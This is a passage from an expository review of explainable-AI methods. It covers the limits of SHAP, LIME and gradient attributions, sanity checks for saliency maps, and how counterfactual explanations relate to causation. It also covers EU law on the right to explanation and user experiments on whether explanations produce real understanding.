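The theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show how the methods perform on models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images. They found the true answers by changing one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and running the network again. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as random guessing in almost every test. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on the tables, but every method was close to chance on images. The networks were small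 by current standards, but the results suggest that the failures the theorem describes are not limited to contrived examples.

People already use importance scores to draw causal conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

The gradient avoids the problem with distant cases because it depends only on the model's behaviour right next to the input. At x = 0 it correctly distinguishes x from −x. But a user can't determine from the gradient alone how small a change must be for it to stay accurate. The function x − 0.01 × sin(1000x) never differs from x by more than 0.01, yet its gradient at zero is −9. Günther and colleagues use such oscillations to prove that gradients can be uninformative even about models that are almost linear.

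Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other cases that the prediction alone doesn't rule out. By this standard, SHAP is uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth, and no finite number of explanations changes that. It becomes informative if the user knows that the tree has a limited depth. The test is strict in that the user must be able to rule out a pattern with certainty, not just reasonably think it unlikely, but lenient in that ruling out a single pattern is enough. The researchers suggest telling users how complex the model is along with the explanation, and they think such methods can still be useful for debugging and exploring data.

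*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of their importance taken from a single model can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two inputs carry nearly the same information, a model may learn to rely on either, so the top-ranked input may change when a bank retrains its model. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which inputs matter in general, but less serious for a rejected applicant, who is asking about the model that rejected them.

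### Running the model again

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model on changed inputs. To find out whether an output responds to an input, pick random values of that input within the range of interest and see whether any of them changes the output noticeably. If the output can't change faster than some known rate L, the chance of detecting a real effect after n runs is at least

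1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range and ε is the smallest effect that counts. With L = 1, a range of 5 per cent and an effect of 1 per cent, five runs detect the effect with a probability of about 92 per cent and never raise a false alarm. Knowing L doesn't rescue SHAP or integrated gradients, because the impossibility theorem still holds for models with such a limit.

The number of model runs this test needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark. That is feasible for a company that owns the model, but not for a borrower who was denied a loan.

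Changing the input and rerunning the model directly tests how that change affects the output, which is what the user wants to know. An attribution combines the results of many such changes into one number, from which the user can't recover the individual results.

### Sanity checks for saliency maps

Researchers had practical reasons to distrust attributions before these theorems. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the model. They replaced a trained image classifier's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output layer, and drew the maps again. In a second test, they trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could fit only by memorising the training data.

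When the network's parameters were randomized, the gradient maps changed a great deal, as they should. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that produces cleaner pictures, hardly changed. With integrated gradients, a bird's outline stayed visible after several blocks of the network were randomized, although the pattern of positive and negative scores had quickly become unrelated to the original. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily have mistaken them for explanations of the classifier.

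Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images had partly produced these results. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a trained network and a random one may both respond to the digit, and the two maps will rightly look alike. They therefore paired images, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group and ignore the other. Guided backpropagation now highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one. They agree that a method must depend on the model, but suspect that this requirement is too weak to separate good methods from bad ones. The earlier examples support them, since SHAP depends on the model but can't distinguish x from −x at zero.

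Researchers still use the check. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applied it to several methods by randomising three layers of an image classifier, and the maps from one method, SplitLRP, stayed almost identical. Others have extended the check to sparse autoencoders, which are tools for studying what happens inside a network. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) and *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) found that common quality scores for these tools were nearly as high when the network, or part of the autoencoder, was random.

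*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis found apparent responses. It proposes that researchers routinely run their methods on randomised networks too, and report only results that stand out from those the randomised networks produce. It adds that this is a minimal test, because several incompatible explanations can fit the same inputs and outputs equally well.

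### What a user can infer from a score

The best defence of SHAP is that, as Janzing and colleagues interpret it, the score explains why an output deviates from the average output. They say an input with its average value contributes nothing to the deviation, so zero is the right score. The applicant with an average income differs from the bank's average applicant only in debt, so debt accounts for the entire gap between 10 and 24. This explanation suits someone who wants to know why they did worse than other people, but not someone who wants to know what would have got them the loan.

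If an interventional score is calculated exactly and isn't zero, it proves that the model uses the input, which makes the input a direct cause of the output in Woodward's sense. This is because if the output never depended on the input, every difference in the Shapley formula would be zero, and so would the score. Both inputs to the OR model are direct causes, since either one matters when the other is 0. A nonzero conditional score doesn't prove that the model uses the input, since even the unused postcode can have one.

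An input with a score of zero may still be a cause. A user also can't generally infer from a positive score that raising the input would raise the output, or from a large score that changing the input would have a large effect. These inferences need further knowledge about the model. If the applicant knows that the loan model is linear and that the average debt is 8 thousand, they can divide debt's score of −14 by the 7 thousand they owe above the average, and find that each extra thousand lowers the model's output by two points. They can't do this for income, because its score and its difference from the average are both zero.

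A bank could prevent the most likely misreading by printing the comparison ("compared with our average applicant") next to the scores and adding a counterfactual explanation that shows what the model returns when only the income changes.

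## Whether counterfactual explanations identify causes

A bank that writes "with an income of 50,000, you would have got the loan" is reporting what its model returns when only the income entry changes. This is close to Woodward's test for a cause. But for any model, many such statements are true, and a rejection letter has room for only a few, so what applicants learn about causes depends on how the bank chooses which ones to include.

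### How the search works

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed what is now the standard method. They wanted explanations that companies could give without describing a model's internal workings, which they doubted a layperson could follow. Each explanation describes a change to some variables, ideally as small as possible, with all others held fixed.

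The search for a counterfactual keeps the model's parameters fixed and adjusts the input. Given a model f, an actual input x and a target output y′, it looks for the new input x′ that solves

min over x′, max over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first term is a penalty for missing the target, the second is the distance between the new input and the actual one, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. In practice, the program solves for x′, then keeps raising λ and solving again until the output is close enough to the target.

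The recommended distance is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input variable k. To calculate it, one finds the variable's median in the data, measures how far each person is from that median, and takes the median of those gaps. Dividing by it makes a change count for less if the variable differs a lot between people. Adding up absolute differences, rather than their squares, favours solutions that change only a few variables, which are easier to read.

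The earlier loan model, score = income − 2 × debt, rejects an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15, who scores 10 and needs 20. Suppose the median absolute deviation is 10 for income and 4 for debt. Raising the income by 10 is then a distance of 10/10 = 1, and lowering the debt by 5 is a distance of 5/4 = 1.25, so the letter mentions income. In a town where debts vary more, with a deviation of 6, the distance for debt is only 5/6, so the letter mentions debt. Both letters are true, and the model and the applicant are the same in each case.

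Wachter and colleagues show how much the counterfactual depends on the distance measure, using a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. One white student had an earlier grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. A search using plain squared distance found that the student would get an average prediction with a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4, and an exam score of 20.6. With the recommended distance, the search kept the grade average at 2.7 and raised the exam score to 34.9. The first searches also returned race values of 0.3 or −1.0, although the data coded race only as 0 for white and 1 for black, so the researchers had to force the variable to take one of those two values.

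The search can also stop at a solution that is better than its immediate neighbours but not the best overall. Wachter and colleagues therefore run it from several random starting points and keep the best result, which is probably close to the smallest possible change but may not be the smallest.

### Sara's loan

Baron applies the method to an imaginary applicant called Sara, who is 25 and single, lives in the suburb of Fitzroy, earns 60,000, and has 20,000 in savings and 200,000 in debt. The bank's model turns her down, and the bank sends her three changes, any one of which would have reversed the result:

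- 4,000 more in income
- 4,000 more in savings
- an age six years lower

Each item on the list changes one input, holds the others fixed and flips the output. By Woodward's test, income, savings and age were all causes of the refusal, and if Sara believes this, her belief is true. But the list is easy to misread. Baron says that the bank refused Sara partly because she was too young, but the output flips when her age is lowered by six years, which suggests that she was, if anything, too old.

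People can also learn from counterfactuals how much a change in the inputs affects the output. The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 might learn that either an income of 50 or a debt of 10 would have been enough. If they also know that the model is linear, they can work out why an income of 43 and a debt of 12 falls short. The higher income covers 3/10 of the gap and the lower debt covers 3/5, for a total of 9/10. They couldn't do this calculation from their SHAP scores. If the model isn't linear, they can infer little from the two counterfactuals about what happens between them.

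### Chou's doubt and Baron's two tests

In *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Chou, Moreira and colleagues (2021) reviewed the algorithms that generate counterfactuals from a model's inputs and outputs alone. They concluded that these algorithms are not based on a formal theory of causation, and that the major ones show people spurious correlations instead of causes and effects.

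Chou and colleagues object that methods applied to an already trained model approximate its behaviour from correlations. This criticism fits surrogates better than Wachter's method. A surrogate can go wrong in this way, as the postcode tree did, but Wachter's search runs the model itself on an altered input. "4,000 more in income" therefore describes an intervention on the model rather than a pattern among past applicants. The criticism is stronger if Sara takes the list as a claim about her life, or about who repays loans.

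Baron reads the doubt more narrowly, as a complaint that nobody had checked these counterfactuals against an account of what a cause is. The check is worth making because some true counterfactuals don't identify causes. For example, if you hadn't written an "a", you wouldn't have written the word "party", but writing the "a" was part of writing "party", not a cause of it.

Baron therefore sets two tests. A method passes basic certification if the information it gives is always causal, and complete certification if it always gives all the causes. Baron concludes that Wachter's method passes only basic certification.

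### How the nearest change can hide a cause

A counterfactual explanation can leave out causes. If a small change to one input flips the output, and a large change to another also flips it, both inputs are causes, but a search for the nearest change returns only the first. This is why the loan applicant's letter included income but not debt.

In Baron's example, Alex applies for a loan at a bank that records race. The model rejects him, and he suspects that his race was a cause, which would give him grounds to contest the decision. Suppose he is right. A dishonest bank can define distance so that any change to race counts as larger than any change to income, savings or debt. As long as some change to those would have got Alex the loan, race never appears in his list, even though every statement in the list is true.

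A bank could also do this with good intentions. Many versions of the method exclude changes that a person can't make, because advice to become younger or change race is useless. Baron points out that this rule almost guarantees that protected characteristics will be missing from the list, even when they were causes.

The recommended distance can cause the same problem by accident. Suppose that 80 per cent of applicants have a 0 for race and 20 per cent have a 1. The median is 0, and most applicants are at a distance of 0 from it, so the median absolute deviation is also 0. The formula then divides by zero, which makes any change of race infinitely distant. The same happens with every yes-or-no variable unless the two answers are equally common. A programmer has to substitute another number for the zero, and that choice can determine whether race ever appears in an explanation.

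Wachter and colleagues themselves warn that a counterfactual that changes someone's race is evidence that the decision depended on race, but one that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant. In the law-school experiment, the same network scored black and white students, but the final explanations for black students included "and you were 'white'", while those for white students didn't mention race.

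### Whether an unused input can pass as part of a cause

Baron's first conclusion, that the information is always causal, is convincing for Sara's list because each item changes a single input. But often no single change is enough to flip the output, and many counterfactuals change 20 or more inputs at once. In these cases, Baron treats all the changed inputs as one combined variable. Changing this variable flips the output, so it is a cause, and Baron calls the inputs inside it parts of a cause. Baron defines part of a cause as an input that isn't a cause on its own but is one in conjunction with others.

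This definition is too broad. The loan model ignores the applicant's postcode, but suppose a search returns "with an income of 50 and a northern postcode, you would have got the loan". The statement is true, since changing income and postcode together flips the output. The definition therefore counts the postcode as part of a cause, though not as a cause on its own. By the same reasoning, every input the model ignores is part of a cause, because one can always pair it with an input that matters.

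The problem affects one of Baron's examples. In a second version of Sara's list, one item combines 4,000 more in income with being married, and Baron infers that income and marital status are together causal. But the item would also be true if the extra income alone was enough to change the model's output, as it was in the first version of the list. To find out, the bank would have to run the model again with the higher income and Sara still single.

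Requiring the change to be exactly minimal solves this. Suppose that x′ is the nearest input that flips the output, and that one of its changed entries could return to its value in x without undoing the flip. Restoring that entry would give an input nearer to x, because every change adds to the distance, so x′ would not be the nearest after all. Every changed entry in an exactly nearest counterfactual is therefore necessary for the flip. Each is also a direct cause by Woodward's definition, which lets the other variables be held fixed at any values, including their new ones.

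In practice, a search isn't guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual. In the law-school experiment, the researchers ran the search once with race set to 0 and once with race set to 1, and kept the closer result. If the run with a student's actual race had stopped early at a poor solution, the other run could have given the closer result even if the network didn't use race. Wachter and colleagues also suggest giving people several counterfactuals, found from different starting points, to show them a range of options, and most of those won't be the nearest.

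A company can fix this after the search with little computation. It restores each changed input to its actual value in turn, reruns the model, and keeps the restored value if the output stays flipped. It repeats this until undoing any one of the remaining changes would reverse the flip. For 20 changed inputs, this takes at most 210 runs. Baron's first verdict holds with this step, but without it the method can't guarantee that every input it mentions made a difference.

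Baron also allows for inputs that depend on one another, and proposes grouping them so that they are changed together. In the extreme case, all the inputs form a single group and Baron counts every one that changed as a partial cause, which would again include the unused postcode. The grouping is also mostly unnecessary for questions about the model, because a person can change the income on an application without changing the savings, however closely the two are related in life. The combination may be unusual, but the model will still return an output for it.

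Baron proposes to achieve complete certification by giving users two lists. The first contains the usual practical counterfactuals. The second is a searchable database of every cause, with entries such as "X1 was a cause on its own" and "X2 and X3 were each parts of a single cause", followed by a guarantee that there are no others. That guarantee only makes sense if the groups are minimal, since otherwise X1 and X2 together would be a further cause. The bigger difficulty is computation, because a model with 20 inputs has 1,048,575 possible groups of inputs, each with many combinations of values to try. Baron accepts that someone still has to show this is feasible.

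Alex could ask the bank to rerun his application with only the race entry changed, once for each alternative, so he doesn't need the whole database. If the result stays the same, race might still matter in combination with something else, so he could ask for the same test at several income levels.

### Changing an entry and changing a life

Sara may read "with 4,000 more in income, you would have got the loan" as advice. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argue that this is a mistake. They use "recourse" to mean the actions a person can take to get an unfavourable decision reversed. A counterfactual explanation describes an input that the model would accept, but not the actions that would change the person's circumstances to match it.

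In their example, a person earns 75,000 a year and has 25,000 in the bank. The model grants a loan when

salary + 5 × balance

reaches 225,000, and this person is at 200,000. With the other entry held fixed, they would need a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But suppose that people in this person's position save 30 per cent of their salary, so that balance = 0.3 × salary + U, where U stands for everything else that affects the balance. One can then work out what a raise would do in three steps:

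1. Use the person's actual figures to find U, which is 25,000 − 0.3 × 75,000 = 2,500.
2. Set the salary to a new value, say 85,000.
3. Recalculate the balance, which becomes 0.3 × 85,000 + 2,500 = 28,000.

The total is now 85,000 + 5 × 28,000 = 225,000, which is just enough. A raise of about 13 per cent is therefore sufficient, although the counterfactual explanation seemed to imply that it would take 33 per cent.

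The error can also go the other way. The applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 15 might take a job that pays 50 but requires a car, and borrow 5 to buy it. The score is then 50 − 2 × 20 = 10, the same as before, so the model rejects them again. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a rice farmer who moves a paddy uphill because a counterfactual recommended more elevation. The higher site is also colder, so the predicted yield may not change.

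They prove that changing only the inputs in the explanation is in general guaranteed to work if and only if those inputs don't affect any others. Otherwise the person would have to keep the other inputs fixed, for example by getting a raise while preventing their savings from growing. They propose instead searching for the set of actions that takes the least effort, and including the actions' effects on other inputs when checking whether the model would approve the person.

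This search needs a causal model of the applicant's life, including how salary affects saving, and their calculation assumes that the model omits no hidden common causes. Wachter and colleagues deliberately left such models out. They argue that accurate ones are very hard to build and to explain to lay people, and that some uses don't need them, such as checking one's file for mistakes. If the bank has recorded your income wrongly, correcting it changes that entry and leaves the others alone.

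A counterfactual explanation can be true even when acting on it fails. "With an income of 50,000, the model would have approved this application" is still true of the applicant who bought the car. Wachter's definition holds all other variables constant. If the bank's letter omits that condition, applicants may read a fact about the model as a promise that a higher income will get them approved. The bank could write "if this application had shown an income of 50,000 and been otherwise identical" and give advice separately.

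### What European law requires

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, contained no binding right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), now the leading judgment, the Court of Justice held that people do have such a right when a decision about them is fully automated.

In that case, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight, and the score it sent her suggested that her credit was very good. An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the ranges of data that the formula treats alike. The expert also wanted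 the company to supply a list of scores from the surrounding year so that she could check the information.

The Court of Justice took the main question to be whether the customer could demand an "exhaustive explanation", but it left the word "exhaustive" out of its answer. The company has to explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't meet that standard. The customer has to be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The Vienna court could find it enough for the company to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is very close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed.

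The words "actually applied" seem to rule out an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful, but they don't require full causal information. A person may know which data a company used but not which of them made a difference in their own case, and a statement about what would happen if the data changed can be true and still leave out a cause. The Court of Justice's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), which isn't binding, goes slightly further in stating that the person must also understand how the company used the data.

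Alex would still have a good argument. According to the judgment, the main purpose of the right is to let people contest a decision, and they can't do that properly without understanding the reasons for it. A list written so that race never appears would defeat this purpose, so a court could find it inadequate, although the judgment doesn't deal with selective lists. If the bank claims that the details are a trade secret, it has to show them to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much Alex may see.

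Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a second right. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for companies that use AI, a person affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and involves a system that the Act lists as high-risk, with some exceptions. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are high-risk, as the leasing industry association Leaseurope notes, so the right is relevant to loans.

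It is unclear whether people can use the right in Article 86 yet. The article falls under the Act's general application date of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, to 2 December 2027 for systems such as credit scoring. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the right formally applies already. But the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk and the duty of developers to supply the instructions a bank would need to explain its system. A bank could argue that nobody can use the right before those rules apply.

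High-risk systems already in use before the Act's third chapter takes effect may remain exempt for longer. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the Act to most of them only if their design later changes significantly.

Article 86 doesn't require full causal information either. The "main elements" of a decision are fewer than all its causes, and the system's role might be only to provide a score that a loan officer consulted. A bank could describe that role without saying what caused the score.

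## What user experiments show about explanations and understanding

The Court of Justice wants people to be able to understand the explanations they receive, but reading a bank's letter doesn't show whether the applicant will understand it. Researchers have tried to find out by experiment, but they have measured several different things as "understanding", and an explanation can score well on one measure and badly on another.

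### How researchers measure understanding

Researchers have five common ways to test whether people understand a model like the earlier loan model, which calculates score = income − 2 × debt and approves anyone who scores 20 or more.

| Measure | What the researcher asks |
|---|---|
| Self-report | How well do you understand why the model rejected this applicant? |
| Forward simulation | Here is a new applicant. What will the model decide? |
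| Counterfactual simulation | The model rejected this applicant. What would it decide if the debt were 10 instead of 15? |
| Error detection | Is the model wrong about this applicant? |
| Decision quality | Would you lend to this applicant? |

Counterfactual simulation comes closest to testing causal understanding, because the person has to predict how changing the input would affect the model's output. An explanation's counterfactual simulatability is how well it lets people make these predictions. Researchers also measure it for explanations that language models write about themselves.

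The same person can score well on one of these measures and badly on another, even when each measure works properly. Someone who relies on the postcode tree will do well at forward simulation but badly at counterfactual simulation. Someone who knows the loan formula will predict every output, but may not notice that the model is wrong about an applicant, because the formula contains no information about who repays. Someone who follows every recommendation from a good model will make good decisions without understanding them.

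A question with a right answer can still fail to test understanding of the model. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions researchers have asked users. Many ask people to agree or disagree with statements such as "Explanations are easily understandable". One asks which three factors, according to the results, most influenced a cancer diagnosis. People can read the answer off the chart, so if the chart misrepresents the model, they can answer correctly while misunderstanding the model.

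In simulation tests, researchers usually want to know how much the explanation adds to what people could already predict:

gain = (correct predictions with explanations − correct predictions without them) / n

Here n is the number of test cases, and a prediction is correct if it matches the model's output, even when that output is wrong. Someone who gets 20 of 32 cases right before seeing explanations and 24 afterwards has a gain of 4/32, or 12.5 percentage points.

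The subtraction matters because people can often predict a model's outputs without knowing anything about the model. If a model labels 90 per cent of film reviews correctly, a person who ignores the explanations and labels every review correctly will predict 90 per cent of its outputs.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

Self-report is the easiest measure to collect, but psychologists had reason to distrust it long before anyone applied it to AI. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes a 2002 study in which Rozenblit and Keil asked people how well they understood everyday devices and natural phenomena. People learned a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, and used it to rate their understanding of 48 items, such as a zip and a can opener. They then wrote a step-by-step causal account of how four of the items work, answered a question that required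 knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation.

People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain in writing how a device worked, and lower again after questions such as how to pick a cylinder lock. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. It was larger for causal mechanisms than for film plots, facts such as national capitals, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Self-reports therefore seem least reliable for causal knowledge, which is what an explanation of a model should provide.

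One possible reason is that people confuse knowing how to use something with knowing how it works. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a speaker who asks "How does this work?" They want instructions, not an account of radio waves. Similarly, a borrower who knows that paying off debt will help could come to believe they know how the bank's model works.

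*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) found the same illusion with explanations of an AI model that predicted whether borrowers would default. The researchers showed SHAP scores for individual cases to 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers, and studied how they came to understand the model as a whole. Technical training was not required. Participants rated their own understanding lower after the researchers examined it. This mistake is easy to make with SHAP scores, since people can misread them as a list of effects.

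People's ratings of their own understanding therefore depend on when they are asked. In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025), an experiment on systems that make recommendations to groups, participants rated their understanding before and after answering six test questions. The researchers used only the later rating in their analysis. That seems sensible, though people who have just discovered how little they know can still misjudge their understanding.

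### Whether explanations help people predict a model

*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) reports the first experiments designed to isolate how explanations affect people's predictions. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The experiments used two networks, one that classified film reviews as positive or negative and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

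In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and then predicted its outputs on new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs on the new cases again. They never saw explanations of the test cases, because some methods include the model's output in the explanation. In the counterfactual test, the students saw an input, the model's output and an altered version of the input. They predicted the model's output for the altered version, first without an explanation of the original output and then with one.

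Hase and Bansal chose cases so that the models were right and wrong equally often, which meant that students who simply gave the true answer would score 50 per cent. They compared five kinds of explanation:

- **LIME**, the linear surrogate described earlier.
- **Anchor**, which lists a few words or values that make the output very likely.
- **Decision boundary**, which shows a series of edits that flips the output.
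- **Prototype**, which shows the most similar stored example.
- **Composite**, which combines the other four.

The gains, in percentage points, were mostly small:

| Method | Film reviews | Income data | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 | 11.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Prototype | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | 9.5 |
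| Composite | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

The first two columns combine both kinds of test, and the last two combine both kinds of data. Only LIME's gain of 11.3 points on income data and the prototype method's gain of 9.5 points on counterfactual tests are statistically significant. Even these are uncertain, since the range for LIME runs from about 2 to 20 points. With 20 comparisons, chance alone would also produce about one significant result on average. But the samples were too small to rule out useful gains from the other methods.

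The two successes are at least plausible. LIME also did better on tables than on images in Bilodeau and colleagues' tests. The prototype method has a different advantage, because its explanations come from the same network that does the classifying. The network classifies each input by finding the most similar stored example, and the explanation shows that example. Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may have helped only in the counterfactual tests because people could see them next to the case they were judging. In the forward tests, people had to remember what they had learned, and some complained that this was hard.

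One failure shows that the other explanations lacked information about how changing a review would affect the output. The original review called a film "bittersweet" and "rich with human events", and the model classified it as positive. When the wording was changed to "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events", the output flipped to negative. After seeing explanations, only 7 of 13 answers were correct. Anchor had listed "bittersweet" as enough for a positive output, but this doesn't show what happens when the word is removed. LIME had given each of its five words a tiny weight, so nothing in its scores suggested that changing three of them would flip the output.

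The students also rated the explanations from 1 to 7 on the question "Does this explanation show me why the system thought what it did?" The ratings didn't predict who would get the counterfactual questions right. On film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. On income data, students gave the composite explanations the second-highest average rating, although those explanations improved their predictions by only 0.3 points.

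Even where students improved, some of the gain could have come from practice, because every student saw the material a second time and no group saw it again without explanations.

### Why a clear model did not help people catch its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) avoided a possible objection to the experiments above, that the explanations themselves were poor, by showing some participants the model itself. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 people estimated apartment prices in New York with the help of a simple linear formula. Some saw the formula and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two inputs (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, but both versions gave the same rounded predictions for nearly all the apartments.

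In the first experiment, 998 people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. Another 252 estimated the prices without a model. Some of those with a model also saw its formula, which had either two or eight inputs and was completely faithful in both cases. People who saw the two-input formula were much better at guessing the model's predictions, but people who saw the eight-input formula were worse at it than any other group, including those who saw only the model's predictions.

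Understanding the short formula didn't lead to better decisions. On ordinary apartments, people who saw it followed the model no more closely than people who saw the eight-input model as a black box, although everyone would have done better, on average, by copying the model. A later experiment measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

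This measure is 1 if participants adopt the model's prediction and 0.5 if they move halfway towards it. It also showed no meaningful difference between the two groups.

Most surprisingly, people who could see the model's formula corrected one of its large mistakes less than people who couldn't. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers found the same pattern in a second experiment with 750 people, with prices scaled down to typical American levels.

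Anyone who saw the formula could have worked out that three bathrooms added more than a million dollars. But to object to the model's price, they also had to notice that the apartment was unusual, and the extra numbers on the screen seem to have distracted them. Two more experiments support this explanation. When people estimated every price themselves before they were shown the model, those who saw the formula became better at correcting it. When the researchers added a note saying that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared.

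The short formula improved people's knowledge of the model, but they paid too little attention to the apartment. This result therefore doesn't show that transparency makes people understand less. A bank that wants loan officers to catch a model's errors may benefit more from flagging unusual applicants than from showing more of the model's workings.

### Perceived and objective understanding in recent studies

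Recent studies more often measure perceived and objective understanding separately, and the two measures still give different results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) describes an experiment in which people chose the best age to start claiming US Social Security, the public pension. One group received no explanations, another received "placebic" explanations with no useful content, and a third received actionable explanations. The actionable explanations led to clearly better scores on a test of what people had learned, but people found the placebic ones just as satisfying. The test measured how well people understood the pension problem, so it isn't direct evidence about whether they understood a model.

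People's preferences among real explanations are also a poor guide to how well they understand a system. Warren and colleagues (2023) tested explanations of an AI system that predicted whether drivers were over the alcohol limit. People were more satisfied with counterfactual explanations ("John would have been under the limit if he had drunk fewer units") than with matching causal ones ("because he drank many units"), but both kinds improved their predictions of the system equally. By contrast, *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), a study of loan decisions, found that people reported understanding counterfactual explanations less well than explanations based on input importance.

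*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 128 people saw seven charts, including SHAP plots and heatmaps, once without a guide and once with a plain-language guide written by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the guides, their agreement with "I understand how the model works" rose from 3.61 to 3.96 on a five-point scale, and their trust in the predictions rose from 3.76 to 4.01. The gain in perceived understanding was similar among the 75 people who passed every attention check.

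The experiment didn't measure whether participants could predict an output, detect an error or judge when to rely on the model. Truss and colleagues accept that the texts may have created an illusion of understanding, and they recommend adding tests of these abilities. The experiment compared the text with a bare chart, so the results also can't show whether a fluent but uninformative text would have worked as well.

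Some of the content could have raised the ratings without explaining anything. The text beside a heatmap of a faulty circuit board said that such heatmaps had increased inspectors' accuracy from 88.6 to 96.3 per cent. Perceived understanding rose by 0.53 points for this chart, more than for any other. This may be a coincidence, since the chart was also one of the hardest to read, but the accuracy figure is a reason to trust the system and does not explain how it works. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* warns that people may believe they know whatever they can easily get from an AI, and may mistake a shallow answer from an authoritative source for a deep one.

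Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, did include an objective test. Sixty people looked at images that three classifiers had labelled identically, compared the explanations, and chose the classifier they thought would be most accurate on new images. The researchers couldn't ask them to predict a classifier's outputs instead, because anyone can name the animal in a photograph. After this first test, one group discussed the explanations with EMCEE, a chatbot the researchers had trained for this purpose. Another group talked to the ordinary model EMCEE was built from, and a control group spent 15 minutes rereading the explanations. Everyone then took the test again.

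Averaged over four explanation methods, the results were:

| Group | Correct choices before | Correct choices after | Change in self-rated understanding (7-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMCEE | 46% | 67% | +1.30 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 46% | 54% | +0.80 |
| Rereading | 45% | 47% | −0.05 |

Rereading improved the control group's choices by only 2 points, 19 fewer than the 21-point improvement with EMCEE, so practice explains little of EMCEE's benefit. This is encouraging, although each group had only 20 people, five for each explanation method. Part of the benefit may have come from clearing up basic confusions, since 87 of the 358 questions people asked the chatbots were about basics such as what a deep learning model is.

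Before the conversations, participants' ratings of their own understanding were a poor guide to their performance. Those who saw heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of an image, chose the right classifier 79 per cent of the time. Those who saw LIME explanations did so 36 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing, yet rated their understanding slightly higher (4.3, against 4.0 for the Grad-CAM group).

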